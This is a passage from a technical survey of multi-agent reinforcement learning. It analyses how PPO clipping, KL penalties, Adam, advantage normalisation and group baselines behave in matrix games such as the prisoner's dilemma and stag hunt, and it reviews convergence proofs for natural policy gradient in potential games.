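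Suppose again that both players cooperate half the time, so the advantages are +0.75 for defecting and −0.75 for cooperating. Each player takes ten gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each on the whole batch, which is large enough to give these values exactly. The upper limit for defecting is 0.5 × 1.2 = 60%, and the lower limit for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so both actions reach their limits when the player defects 60% of the time.

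The first step raises the probability of defecting to 51.9%, exactly as one ordinary gradient step would. After five steps it is 59.2%, still within the clipping range. The sixth takes it to 60.9%, just outside the range, with ratios of 1.22 and 0.78. Both terms of the objective are now flat, so the last four steps leave the policy at 60.9%. Clipping removes the gradient that would push the policy further but doesn't pull it back into the range. With a learning rate of 1, the first step alone would have reached 68%.

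The first step matches the ordinary gradient because of a simple identity. The gradient of the ratio is $\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and at the old policy $\rho = 1$, so

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient, and no ratio has yet moved far enough to be clipped. Minibatches give a noisy estimate of it. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, for a PPO method used in control problems, that clipping changes the objective near the old policy by at most a term proportional to the squared distance from that policy.

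In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe each iteration as one true policy-gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. They prove that the bias grows at most in proportion to the distance from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Some of the bias arises because the updated policy visits different states from those in the batch. A matrix game has only one state, so if the opponent's policy stays fixed, the later steps are also correct until clipping begins.

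However, the opponent is also updating. Suppose one stag hunter hunts stag 70% of the time and the other 80%. With the threshold at 75%, the first moves towards stag and the second away from it. With enough steps on one batch, clipping stops the first only at 84% and the second only at 64%. By then they have swapped sides of the threshold, and each has kept moving in a direction that had become wrong for it.

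Clipping also treats rare and common actions differently. A player that defects 1% of the time can raise this to 1.2% before clipping removes the samples of defection from the gradient, which then falls to about a hundredth of its previous size. Natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 makes a similar change here, multiplying the odds of defecting by 1.22. But if all the payoffs were ten times larger, natural policy gradient would multiply the odds by about 7, while the clipping limit would stay the same.

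An update can also fall short of the limit. At 99% cooperation, plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 are so small that the player would need over 40 to reach it.

### Penalising divergence instead of clipping

A different way to limit the update is to subtract a penalty for diverging from the old policy. In a matrix game, consider the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a) A(a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

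Since the probabilities must sum to 1, at the maximum the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ has to be the same for every action. The derivative is $A(a) - \beta \log\left(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\right) - \beta$, which gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the natural-gradient update with learning rate $\eta = 1/\beta$. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) analyses a form of PPO that becomes the replicator equation, with the critic's estimates in place of the true values, as the steps shrink to zero.

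Schulman and colleagues also proposed a penalty version of PPO, but theirs has the two policies the other way round, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ as the penalty, the same calculation gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\mu - A(a)},$$

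where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For small steps the two rules agree. From even odds in the prisoner's dilemma with $\beta = 10$, both lower cooperation to 46.3%. With $\beta = 1$, the natural-gradient rule lowers it to 18% and PPO's rule to 23%. PPO's rule is gentler on very bad actions because their probability falls in inverse proportion to how bad they are, not exponentially.

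PPO also adjusts the penalty weight $\beta$ during training, halving it when an update's divergence is less than two thirds of a target and doubling it when the divergence is more than one and a half times the target. A matrix-game player therefore has no fixed learning rate. Holding the divergence at 0.003, the smallest target that Schulman and colleagues tried, requires a learning rate of about 0.1 when both players cooperate half the time and more than ten times that when both defect 99% of the time.

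In practice PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on the penalised objective instead of solving it exactly. The penalty has zero gradient at the old policy, so the first step is again the ordinary policy gradient. The updated policy approaches the exact solution only if the player takes enough steps.

Most implementations use clipping because it did better than a penalty in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues trained single agents on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. Those tasks had no other learners, so the ranking may not carry over to games.

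### Normalisation, Adam, the critic and the batch

Several standard parts of a PPO implementation matter as much in a matrix game as clipping does. Many implementations, for example, normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, the four possible rewards are equally likely and their standard deviation is 1.92, so normalisation roughly halves the step. When both cooperate 99% of the time, nearly every reward is 3 and the standard deviation is only 0.36, so normalisation nearly triples the step.

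The Adam optimiser, which Schulman and colleagues recommend for the gradient steps, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, each logit moves by about the learning rate per step, however small the gradient is. The table gives the change in the logit gap between cooperating and defecting after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, using exact gradients.

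| Rule | Both cooperate 50% | Both cooperate 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | −0.150 | −0.199 |
| First PPO step, plain gradient | −0.075 | −0.004 |
| First PPO step, normalised advantages | −0.039 | −0.011 |
| First PPO step, Adam | −0.200 | −0.200 |

Practitioners use much smaller learning rates with Adam, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the absolute numbers. Like the natural gradient, Adam removes the slowdown near deterministic policies, but it also removes most of the information about the size of payoff differences. A stag hunter whose partner hunts stag 60% of the time loses 0.6 by hunting stag, and one whose partner does so 80% of the time gains 0.2. The first hunter's logit gap moves three times as fast as the second's under the natural gradient, but at the same speed under Adam with exact gradients. Adam's steps are smaller with noisy gradients, because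 noise raises its estimate of the typical gradient size without raising the average gradient.

Adam also has momentum, so when clipping sets the gradient to zero, the running average of past gradients is still nonzero and the policy keeps moving past the limit. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, the remaining momentum can move the policy as far as nine more full steps would.

Normalising the advantages also changes the effect of the entropy bonus. At a resting point the ratios are all 1, so clipping is inactive. PPO with raw advantages therefore settles at the same quantal response equilibria as natural policy gradient, with temperature $\tau = c$, where $c$ is the entropy coefficient. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the temperature to $c\sigma$. In the prisoner's dilemma with $c = 1$, two identical players then settle at about 33% cooperation instead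 of 23%. An experimenter therefore needs to know how the code scales the advantages to work out the temperature from the entropy coefficient.

An error in the critic adds the same amount to both advantages in a matrix game. This doesn't change the average first step, since a constant baseline cancels out of the policy gradient, but it can change later steps because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. If the critic's estimate is 1.25 instead of 2.25 when both actions are equally likely, the advantages become +1.75 for defecting and +0.25 for cooperating. Once the probability of defecting passes 60%, clipping removes its samples from the gradient, while samples of cooperation still raise the probability of cooperating, so the policy hovers around 60%. Such errors are hard to avoid in a game because the value of the player's policy changes whenever its opponent's policy does.

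A small batch often contains only one of the two actions, so the player can't compare their rewards. A player that defects 1% of the time will produce no defections in 72% of batches of 32 rounds, while a batch of 1,000 rounds will contain about ten. If both players cooperate throughout a batch, the normalised advantages are all zero. When a rare defection does appear in a small batch, clipping limits its effect on the update. With the sampled natural gradient, one defection shifted the logit gap by 50 at a learning rate of 0.1. PPO stops using that sample after a shift of about 0.18, though a single large step can overshoot.

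### One network for all players

Researchers often train one network that chooses actions for every player. In a symmetric matrix game, all players then always have the same policy. Two stag hunters can't start on opposite sides of the 75% threshold, so with exact gradients their shared starting policy determines whether they end at stag or hare. They also can't learn an equilibrium that requires different policies unless the network's input identifies the player it is acting for.

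Sharing a network doesn't by itself make the players cooperative. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that cooperation depends on how each action's update counts the other players' rewards. Their players are several answers that one language model gives to the same prompt, and each answer's reward depends on the whole group. The expected update follows the gradient of each player's own reward plus $\alpha$ times its effect on the others' rewards. If each player uses its own reward with an independent baseline, $\alpha = 0$ and the resting points are symmetric equilibria of the original game. If every player receives the total reward, $\alpha = 1$.

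GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic, subtracts the average reward of the group. For a group of $K$ players this gives $\alpha = -1/(K-1)$, so each player learns to do better than the others. With two players $\alpha = -1$, and each in effect maximises the difference between its own reward and its opponent's. We can work out what this does to a player that cooperates with probability $p$ against a copy of itself:

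| Rewards in the update | Gain from cooperating, prisoner's dilemma | Gain from hunting stag, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward ($\alpha = 0$) | $-(1+p)$ | $4p - 3$ |
| Total reward ($\alpha = 1$) | $3 - 2p$ | $8p - 3$ |
| Reward relative to the other player ($\alpha = -1$) | $-5$ | $-3$ |

Players trained on the total reward learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, where $p$ is the probability of hunting stag, players trained on relative rewards learn to hunt hare from any starting point, even $p = 0.99$. A critic that estimates the average reward over many past rounds doesn't cause this problem. Normalising over a batch that contains both players' rewards causes it only weakly, since each reward is a small part of the mean.

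Gao and colleagues tested their predictions on a language model with 9 billion parameters that chose among four answers. In all 12 runs for which they had an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018 in total. In simulations with clipping and up to eight passes over each batch, the end points stayed within 0.074 of the predicted ones. So clipping and data reuse had little effect on the end points in those simulations, while the choice of baseline moved them by 0.50 to 1.10.

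### Convergence proofs for a single learner

PPO was widely used for years before anyone proved that the clipped version converges. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that a variant of it reaches the best policy. The variant first finds an improved policy by multiplying action probabilities by exponential factors, then fits a two-layer neural network to the result. After $T$ iterations, the best policy so far is within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the optimum, up to approximation error, and the clip range affects only the constant in this bound. The proof assumes that the critic's network can represent the value function of any policy. Because the exponential factors replace PPO's plain gradient steps, the variant is closer to multiplicative weights than the PPO used in practice is.

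Döring and colleagues keep the repeated gradient steps. They assume bounded rewards, advantage estimates with limited bias, and a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded gradients that change smoothly with the parameters. They also simplify the clipping by dropping every sample whose ratio leaves the range, in either direction. For exact gradients, with $C$ batches, $K$ steps per batch and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, they prove

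$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{\eta^2}{6}(K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\Delta_0$ is how far it starts below its maximum, and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is the cost of reusing old data, and it vanishes when $K = 1$. They prove a similar result for sampled gradients.

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) added a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. They bound the average squared gradient and the critic's average error together, with separate terms for clipping, batch size, data reuse and the critic's lag. If the learning rates and the permitted divergence shrink and the batches grow at suitable rates, both averages fall as $T^{-2/5}$ over $T$ updates. For a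 fixed divergence, the clipping term in the bound grows as the clip range narrows, so a narrower range isn't automatically safer.

These two 2026 proofs show that the gradient becomes small, which is weaker than showing that the learner finds the best policy. For example, softmax players that almost always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also have a tiny gradient. The analysis by Su and colleagues requires a fixed reward mechanism, a critic that can represent the true values, no advantage normalisation, and a minimum probability for every action, so its guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural PPO. Even a lone learner facing a constant opponent in the prisoner's dilemma would eventually violate the minimum-probability condition, because its probability of cooperating goes to zero.

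A learning opponent violates a more basic assumption of all three proofs, that $J$ is a fixed function of one player's parameters. In the clipped update above, each player's batch implies that moving to 39% cooperation will raise its average reward from 2.25 to 2.41. Because both players move, each ends up with 2.02 instead.

Döring and colleagues' argument adds up the improvements from successive steps. Each step raises $J$ by an amount related to the squared gradient, and the total rise can't exceed $\Delta_0$, so the gradient must eventually become small. This argument fails in matching pennies, where each player can keep improving against the opponent's latest policy forever because the opponent's next update cancels the gain. The assumptions about the critic fail for a similar reason. Su and colleagues require the best critic to change only when the player's own policy does, but here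 it also changes when the opponent's does.

### Several PPO learners

Zhao and colleagues proved that a multi-agent version of PPO converges to the best joint policy. Their agents all receive the same reward and update in sequence, and each agent's action depends on the actions of those before it. Their KL penalty takes the new policy as its first argument, which gives the natural-gradient step in a matrix game. Because the reward is shared, all the updates can improve the same function. Players with separate rewards generally have no such function.

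Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026), in *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, studied two agents with separate rewards that expand linked networks, such as hydrogen stations and the plants that supply them. They looked at how far the policy drifts over training, measured by the sum of the divergences between successive policies. For updates in which clipping is inactive, they prove that noise in the advantages alone produces an expected divergence of at least

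$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \sigma^2 \lambda_{\min}(F)$$

per update, up to smaller terms. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. If that eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of such updates. For the penalised step, which is the natural-gradient update, they prove that the total drift stays bounded.

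The contrast is partly due to the learning rates. The penalised step has a bounded total because its penalty weight grows during training, which shrinks its learning rate, while PPO's learning rate stays constant. The lower bound is also uninformative for a softmax player with one logit per action, because that player's Fisher matrix is singular and its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that PPO's drift diverges in practice. In their ten PPO runs of 1,000 iterations on one network, the total ranged from 0.003 to 2.21. Their theorem concerns how much the policies move, and they do not establish what the equilibria of their game are.

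None of these proofs covers several PPO learners that each pursue their own reward. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that independent PPO has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when the players use neural networks and update at the same time. Researchers therefore have to measure the outcome. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, PPO's exploitability in one game rose from 0.12 to 0.21 as the clip range widened from 0.02 to 0.2. Existing theorems for players with separate rewards mostly concern natural policy gradient and multiplicative weights with exact payoffs. PPO comes close to those rules when it solves the penalised objective almost completely in small steps, but the usual combination of clipping, Adam and normalised advantages produces different updates.

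## Potential games: proved convergence to some Nash equilibrium

The strongest guarantees for natural-gradient players with separate rewards concern potential games, in which one function tracks every player's gain from deviating. When each player improves its own reward, it also raises this function, so the players in effect maximize the same objective. Under certain conditions, they provably reach a Nash equilibrium. But this function isn't the players' total payoff, and the equilibrium that maximizes it can have a lower total payoff than another equilibrium.

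### The potentials of the two running games

A normal-form game is a potential game if some function $\phi$ of the joint action changes by exactly the deviator's gain whenever one player deviates. If player $i$ switches from action $x$ to action $y$ while the others play $a_{-i}$, this means

$$\phi(y, a_{-i}) - \phi(x, a_{-i}) = r_i(y, a_{-i}) - r_i(x, a_{-i}).$$

We can build the potential of the prisoner's dilemma one deviation at a time, starting from 0 at mutual cooperation. A player who defects from there gains 2, so the potential with one defector is 2. The other player then gains 1 by defecting too, so the potential at mutual defection is 3. In the stag hunt, we set the potential to 0 when both players hunt stag. A player who switches to hare loses 1, so the potential with one hare hunter is −1. The other player then gains 3 by switching too, so the potential when both hunt hare is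 2.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma: potential | Total payoff | Stag hunt: potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, or both hunt stag | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| One of each | 2 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Both defect, or both hunt hare | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential rises as the total payoff falls, so proving that learners reach the potential's maximum also proves that they end in mutual defection.

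The stag hunt has two peaks, one at each pure equilibrium, and the higher one is at hare. If the players hunt stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected potential is

$$\Phi = 2 - 3p - 3q + 4pq.$$

The potential's slope in $p$ is $4q - 3$, which is the first player's gain from hunting stag instead of hare. The mixed equilibrium at $p = q = 3/4$ is a saddle point with a potential of −0.25. The potential is 0 when both players choose at even odds, the same as when both always hunt stag. A learning rule that raises the potential at every update therefore can't take two players from even odds to stag, because the potential would have to fall back to 0.

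Matching pennies has no potential. Suppose both coins start on heads. The column player gains 2 by switching to tails, and the row player then gains 2 by doing the same. The column player then gains 2 by switching back to heads, and the row player gains 2 by following. Both coins are back on heads and the gains total 8, but they would have to total zero if the game had a potential. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the gains around such a loop always cancel, so every such game has a potential.

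### Potentials in games with states

In a Markov game, the same condition applies to long-run values instead of one-shot payoffs. The game is a Markov potential game if a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy satisfies

$$\Phi^{\pi'}(s) - \Phi^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi'}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

for every starting state $s$, every player $i$, and any two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in that player's part. Games in which all players receive the same reward qualify automatically, with the common value as the potential. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, show that these games always have an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

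They also show that looking at each state separately doesn't settle whether a Markov game has a potential. Some Markov potential games contain states whose one-shot games are zero-sum. Conversely, a game can have a potential in every state but none overall. Suppose two players choose heads or tails in a first state that pays nothing. If the coins match, they move to a state that pays the row player 1 and the column player −1 whatever they do. Otherwise, they move to a state with the signs reversed. Each state is trivially a potential game because no action there affects the immediate reward, but the game as a whole is matching pennies with delayed payment, which has no potential.

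The problem comes from actions that influence the next state. If actions do not influence it, the discounted sum of the state potentials is a potential for the whole game.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma fails the test once players can react to the previous round. Take a discount factor of 0.9, and let two players who always cooperate change their policies one at a time:

1. The first player switches to always defecting and gains 20.
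2. The second player switches to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and gains 9.
3. The first player goes back to always cooperating and gains 16.
4. The second player goes back to always cooperating, which changes nothing.

The players return to their original policies after total gains of 45, so no potential function exists. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, but the convergence theorems that cover it don't apply when the players have memory.

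### Why natural-gradient players converge

Fox and colleagues prove that players who each run natural policy gradient in a Markov potential game converge to a Nash equilibrium.

The first step is to show that the players' independent updates together equal a single natural-gradient step on $\Phi$, even though no player knows $\Phi$. This holds because $\Phi$ and $V_i$ change by the same amount when player $i$ changes its parameters, so $\nabla_{\theta_i}\Phi = \nabla_{\theta_i}V_i$, and because the Fisher matrix of the joint policy has a separate block for each player.

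In the second step, Fox and colleagues show that $\Phi$ never falls. Each player computes its update as if the others were standing still, and their simultaneous moves could in principle cancel the improvement. To rule this out, they bound the curvature of $\Phi$, which limits the damage from simultaneous moves to a term proportional to $\eta^2$. The improvement itself is proportional to $\eta$, so it wins if the learning rate is small enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

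$$\eta < \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{27\, n^2 A_{\max}^2 M}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of players and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any player has. The mismatch coefficient $M$ is the largest factor by which two joint policies can differ in how often they visit a state. Doubling the number of players or actions cuts the permitted learning rate to a quarter, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it to a thousandth. In a one-shot game, the guaranteed improvement works out as

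$$\Phi^{t+1} - \Phi^{t} \ge \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a)\, A_i(a)^2.$$

The inner sum is the variance of the player's average payoff across its own actions. The potential therefore keeps rising until all the actions each player still uses give that player the same average payoff.

The third step shows that the players can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, provided that all actions start with positive probability. Since $\Phi$ has a maximum and never falls, it must level off, and it can do so only at fixed points of the update. Some fixed points aren't equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players converged to one of these, some action would have a positive advantage at the limit while its probability shrank to zero. But its advantage would already be positive near the limit, so multiplicative weights would raise its probability at every update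 there, and the probability couldn't shrink to zero.

For this argument to show that the policies themselves converge, the fixed points must be isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no others. Both running games satisfy this condition. The prisoner's dilemma would not if the payoff for cooperating with a defector were 1 instead of 0. Both actions would then have the same payoff against an opponent who always defects, so every cooperation probability would give a fixed point. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) also rely on isolation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play in Markov Potential Games*. They suspect that the theorem holds without it but leave the question open.

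The learning-rate condition is very conservative. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by 5, it requires a rate below 1/432, equivalent to about 0.0005 with the original payoffs. Learning at that rate would be about 200 times slower than in the earlier examples, which used 0.1. The potential of the prisoner's dilemma rises at any learning rate, because both players always move towards defection. Other potential games do need some limit, because large steps can make multiplicative weights chaotic.

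### How many updates it takes

Fox and colleagues give no rate of convergence. Zhang and colleagues proved the first rate for natural policy gradient in these games. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improved the rate's dependence on the target accuracy $\epsilon$. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) kept Zhang and colleagues' dependence on $\epsilon$ but needed fewer additional assumptions than Sun and colleagues' result.

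| Result | Quantity that shrinks | Updates needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ | Growth with number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Average squared Nash gap | order $1/(c\,\epsilon^2)$ | $n$ |
| Alatur and colleagues | Average Nash gap | order $1/(c\,\epsilon^2)$ | $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Sun and colleagues | Average Nash gap | order $1/(c\,\delta\,\epsilon)$ | $\sqrt{n}$ |

The averages cover all the policies in a training run because the Nash gap can rise from one update to the next even while the potential increases. A small average guarantees that at least one of those policies was close to equilibrium, but not that the last one is.

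The constant $c$ is the smallest probability that any player, in any state and at any update, gives to its currently best action (or actions, if tied). In a one-shot game, the player with the most to gain contributes at least $c$ times the squared Nash gap to the sum in the inequality above, so each update raises the potential by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,c\,(\text{gap})^2$. The total rise can't exceed the range of the potential, so the squared gaps have a finite sum and their average over $T$ updates falls as $1/T$. Getting the gap down to $\epsilon$ therefore takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ updates.

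Zhang and colleagues show that $c$ is positive for any given run, but its value depends on the run and can be extremely small. In a game, the other players can make an action best after a player has almost stopped using it. This doesn't happen to a lone natural-gradient player in a fixed one-shot problem, because its best action never changes and keeps gaining probability.

To show the effect, Zhang and colleagues built a two-player game with a shared reward, three actions for one player and two for the other. Starting from uniform policies, natural policy gradient stalled from about iteration 100 to 400. During the stall, the gradient and the best action's probability were both close to zero, but the Nash gap was not. The players eventually reached an equilibrium. The ordinary policy gradient stalled similarly and was generally slower.

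Sun and colleagues get from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$ by comparing each update with a jump straight to the best reply. They show that one update captures at least a fraction of roughly $c\,\delta\,\eta$ of what the jump would gain. Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference between the payoffs of a player's best and second-best actions at any point in the run. Because the improvement is now proportional to the gap and not to its square, the gaps themselves have a finite sum. For a one-shot game with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, they prove

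$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \text{Nash gap}(\pi^k) \le \frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{c\,\delta}\right),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the highest value of the potential when its lowest value is at least 0.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by 5 and both players starting at even odds. The potential is then 0, 0.4 or 0.6, so $\phi_{\max} = 0.6$. Defecting is always the best action, and its probability starts at 0.5 and only rises, so $c = 0.5$. Its payoff advantage is $(1+q)/5$, where $q$ is the other player's probability of cooperating. The advantage shrinks towards 0.2 as cooperation disappears, so we can use $\delta = 0.2$. The bound is

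$$\frac{1.2}{K}\left(1 + \frac{2.83}{0.1}\right) \approx \frac{35}{K}.$$

If we run the update, the Nash gaps over the whole run add up to about 2. The average gap is therefore about $2/K$ once the players have settled, and the bound is about 17 times that. The bound is loose partly because it counts the potential's full range of 0.6, when only 0.25 remains above the starting point. It also combines the worst $c$, which occurs at the start of the run, with the worst $\delta$, which occurs at the end.

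When the probability of cooperating is one half, the Nash gap is 0.15. The bound on the average gap drops below 0.15 only after 235 updates, when the actual probability of cooperating is less than one in ten million. The last policy improves exponentially fast here, but an average over the whole run doesn't show this.

In the stag hunt, a small $\delta$ makes the bound much looser. With payoffs divided by 4, the bound is again about $35/K$ if both players start at even odds. If they both start by hunting stag 74% of the time, just below the threshold, hare is better by only 0.01 and the bound is about $1{,}600/K$. $\delta$ can be even smaller if players cross the threshold during training.

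To deal with this, Sun and colleagues offer a second version that uses the limit of the payoff difference as the policies settle. In the stag hunt, this limit is 0.25 at the stag equilibrium and 0.75 at the hare equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium it is zero, so the result doesn't apply there. This version adds a term for the updates made before the difference gets close to its limit, and how many there will be isn't known in advance. Alatur and colleagues avoid both $\delta$ and this waiting period, which is why they get the slower $1/\epsilon^2$ rate.

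### Experiments on congestion and distancing

Fox and colleagues tested their result on a congestion game in which four players cross a small network from left to right. At each step, a player earns less when more of the others choose the same link. Over ten runs of each method, players took about 2,000 iterations to settle with the ordinary gradient and about 50 with the natural gradient. With five or more players, those using the ordinary gradient hadn't settled after 3,000 iterations, while eight players using the natural gradient needed fewer than 100.

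Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, which favours the natural gradient because its steps are longer at the same rate. Sun and colleagues removed this advantage by tuning the learning rate of each softmax method separately. They tested the methods on an eight-player distancing game that Fox and colleagues had also used. The players choose among four places and earn more when they share a place with others, but if more than half of them crowd together, everyone's rewards drop until they spread out again. Natural policy gradient was still the fastest of the methods they compared.

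Those runs were far outside the conditions under which convergence is proved. For eight players with four actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, the condition of Fox and colleagues requires a learning rate below about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, even with the most favourable mismatch coefficient. They used a rate more than two million times larger. Both teams also estimated the players' values from sampled play, although their theorems assume exact values.

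Sun and colleagues also tracked the two constants in a random game with a shared reward, played by three players with three, four and five actions. From a uniform start, the probability of the best actions rose towards 1, and the payoff difference settled at a positive value. So neither constant has to become tiny, although we can't judge from one random game how often they do.

The congestion and distancing experiments measured how fast the policies approached their final values or an equilibrium. They do not show whether the players could all have done better at a different equilibrium.

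### Adding an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus removes the need for isolated fixed points and for the constant $c$. If a game has potential $\Phi$, the game with an entropy bonus has potential

$$\Phi_\tau(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + \tau \sum_i H(\pi_i),$$

because a player who changes its policy changes only its own entropy. Cen and colleagues use this function to analyse one-shot potential games. They prove that it never falls if

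$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\left(\min\{\sqrt{n},\, 2\Phi_{\max}\} + \tau\right)},$$

with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a potential between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$. Each update raises it by at least $1/(2\eta)$ times a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. Since the total rise is limited, the policies must eventually move very little per update. Each update also pulls the policy towards the smoothed best reply, so a policy that barely moves must already be close to that reply.

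From uniform policies, the average gap in the game with the bonus falls to $\epsilon$ within order

$$\frac{\min\{\sqrt{n}, \Phi_{\max}\}\,\Phi_{\max}}{\tau^2 \epsilon^2}$$

updates. The number of actions doesn't appear. What the players approach is a quantal response equilibrium, and its Nash gap in the original game can be as large as $\tau \log |\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma at temperature 1, that limit is 0.69, and the actual gap was 0.28.

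To get close to a Nash equilibrium, the players have to lower the temperature along with the target error $\epsilon$, and the number of updates then grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. Cen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in random games with four players and 20 actions each. The players settled sooner at temperature 0.01 than at 0.001, but their Nash gap stopped shrinking at a much larger value.

Zhang and colleagues instead reward each player for the sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities, which penalizes probabilities near zero much more strongly. This also removes $c$ and the isolation assumption, and it works in games with states. The number of updates stays at order $1/\epsilon^2$ but grows with the number of actions. In their two-player example, the bonus got the players past the stall but left them permanently a small distance from equilibrium.

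Neither bonus gives the players a reason to prefer the equilibrium with higher payoffs. In the stag hunt at temperature 0.25, the regularised potential is about 2 at the hare equilibrium and about 0.01 at the one where both players mostly hunt stag.

### Approximate potentials and partial observation

Exact potentials are rare in games with states, so later work allows approximate ones. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, a player's gain from changing its policy may differ from the change in the potential by up to $\alpha$. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) proves convergence results for a projected form of natural policy gradient in these games. The players see the state and their own costs, but not each other's actions or policies.

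If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the average Nash gap over $T$ steps falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. If they update after every step from a single observed cost, the gap falls roughly as $T^{-2/15}$, and halving it takes about 180 times as many steps.

Both bounds level off above zero. The remaining error depends on $\alpha$, on any bias in the players' estimates, and on how strongly one player's action can affect the next state. The results are most useful when this effect is weak, as when many users share machines whose condition depends little on any one of them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme, because if the state is the last pair of actions, each player's action always changes the next state. In the loop of policy changes above, the gains added up to 45 over four changes, so no potential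 can have an error below 45/4, or about 11. For comparison, a player who defects forever against an unconditional cooperator gains 20.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, drop the assumption that players see the full state. Each player has its own hidden state, which only its own actions influence, and the players affect one another through rewards alone. An ideal policy might depend on everything a player has ever observed. Jordan and Kamgarpour restrict it to the last $m$ observations and the actions between them. If old information loses its relevance quickly enough, the restricted game has an approximate potential. In a game of $H$ steps, shortening the memory changes a player's value by at most

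$$4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1},$$

where $\rho$ measures how fast old information fades.

In potential games, one learning rule provably brings players who learn independently close to a Nash equilibrium at some point in training, and the amount of training needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. Each player estimates a model from its own data and shifts a fraction of its probability to the action that currently looks best, which is a different rule from natural policy gradient.

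For a ten-step game with $\rho = 0.5$, the memory bound falls below 0.1 only once $m$ reaches 13, which is longer than the game. Requiring separate states excludes grid worlds where players can block each other or take the same object.

### Exact payoffs and one logit per action

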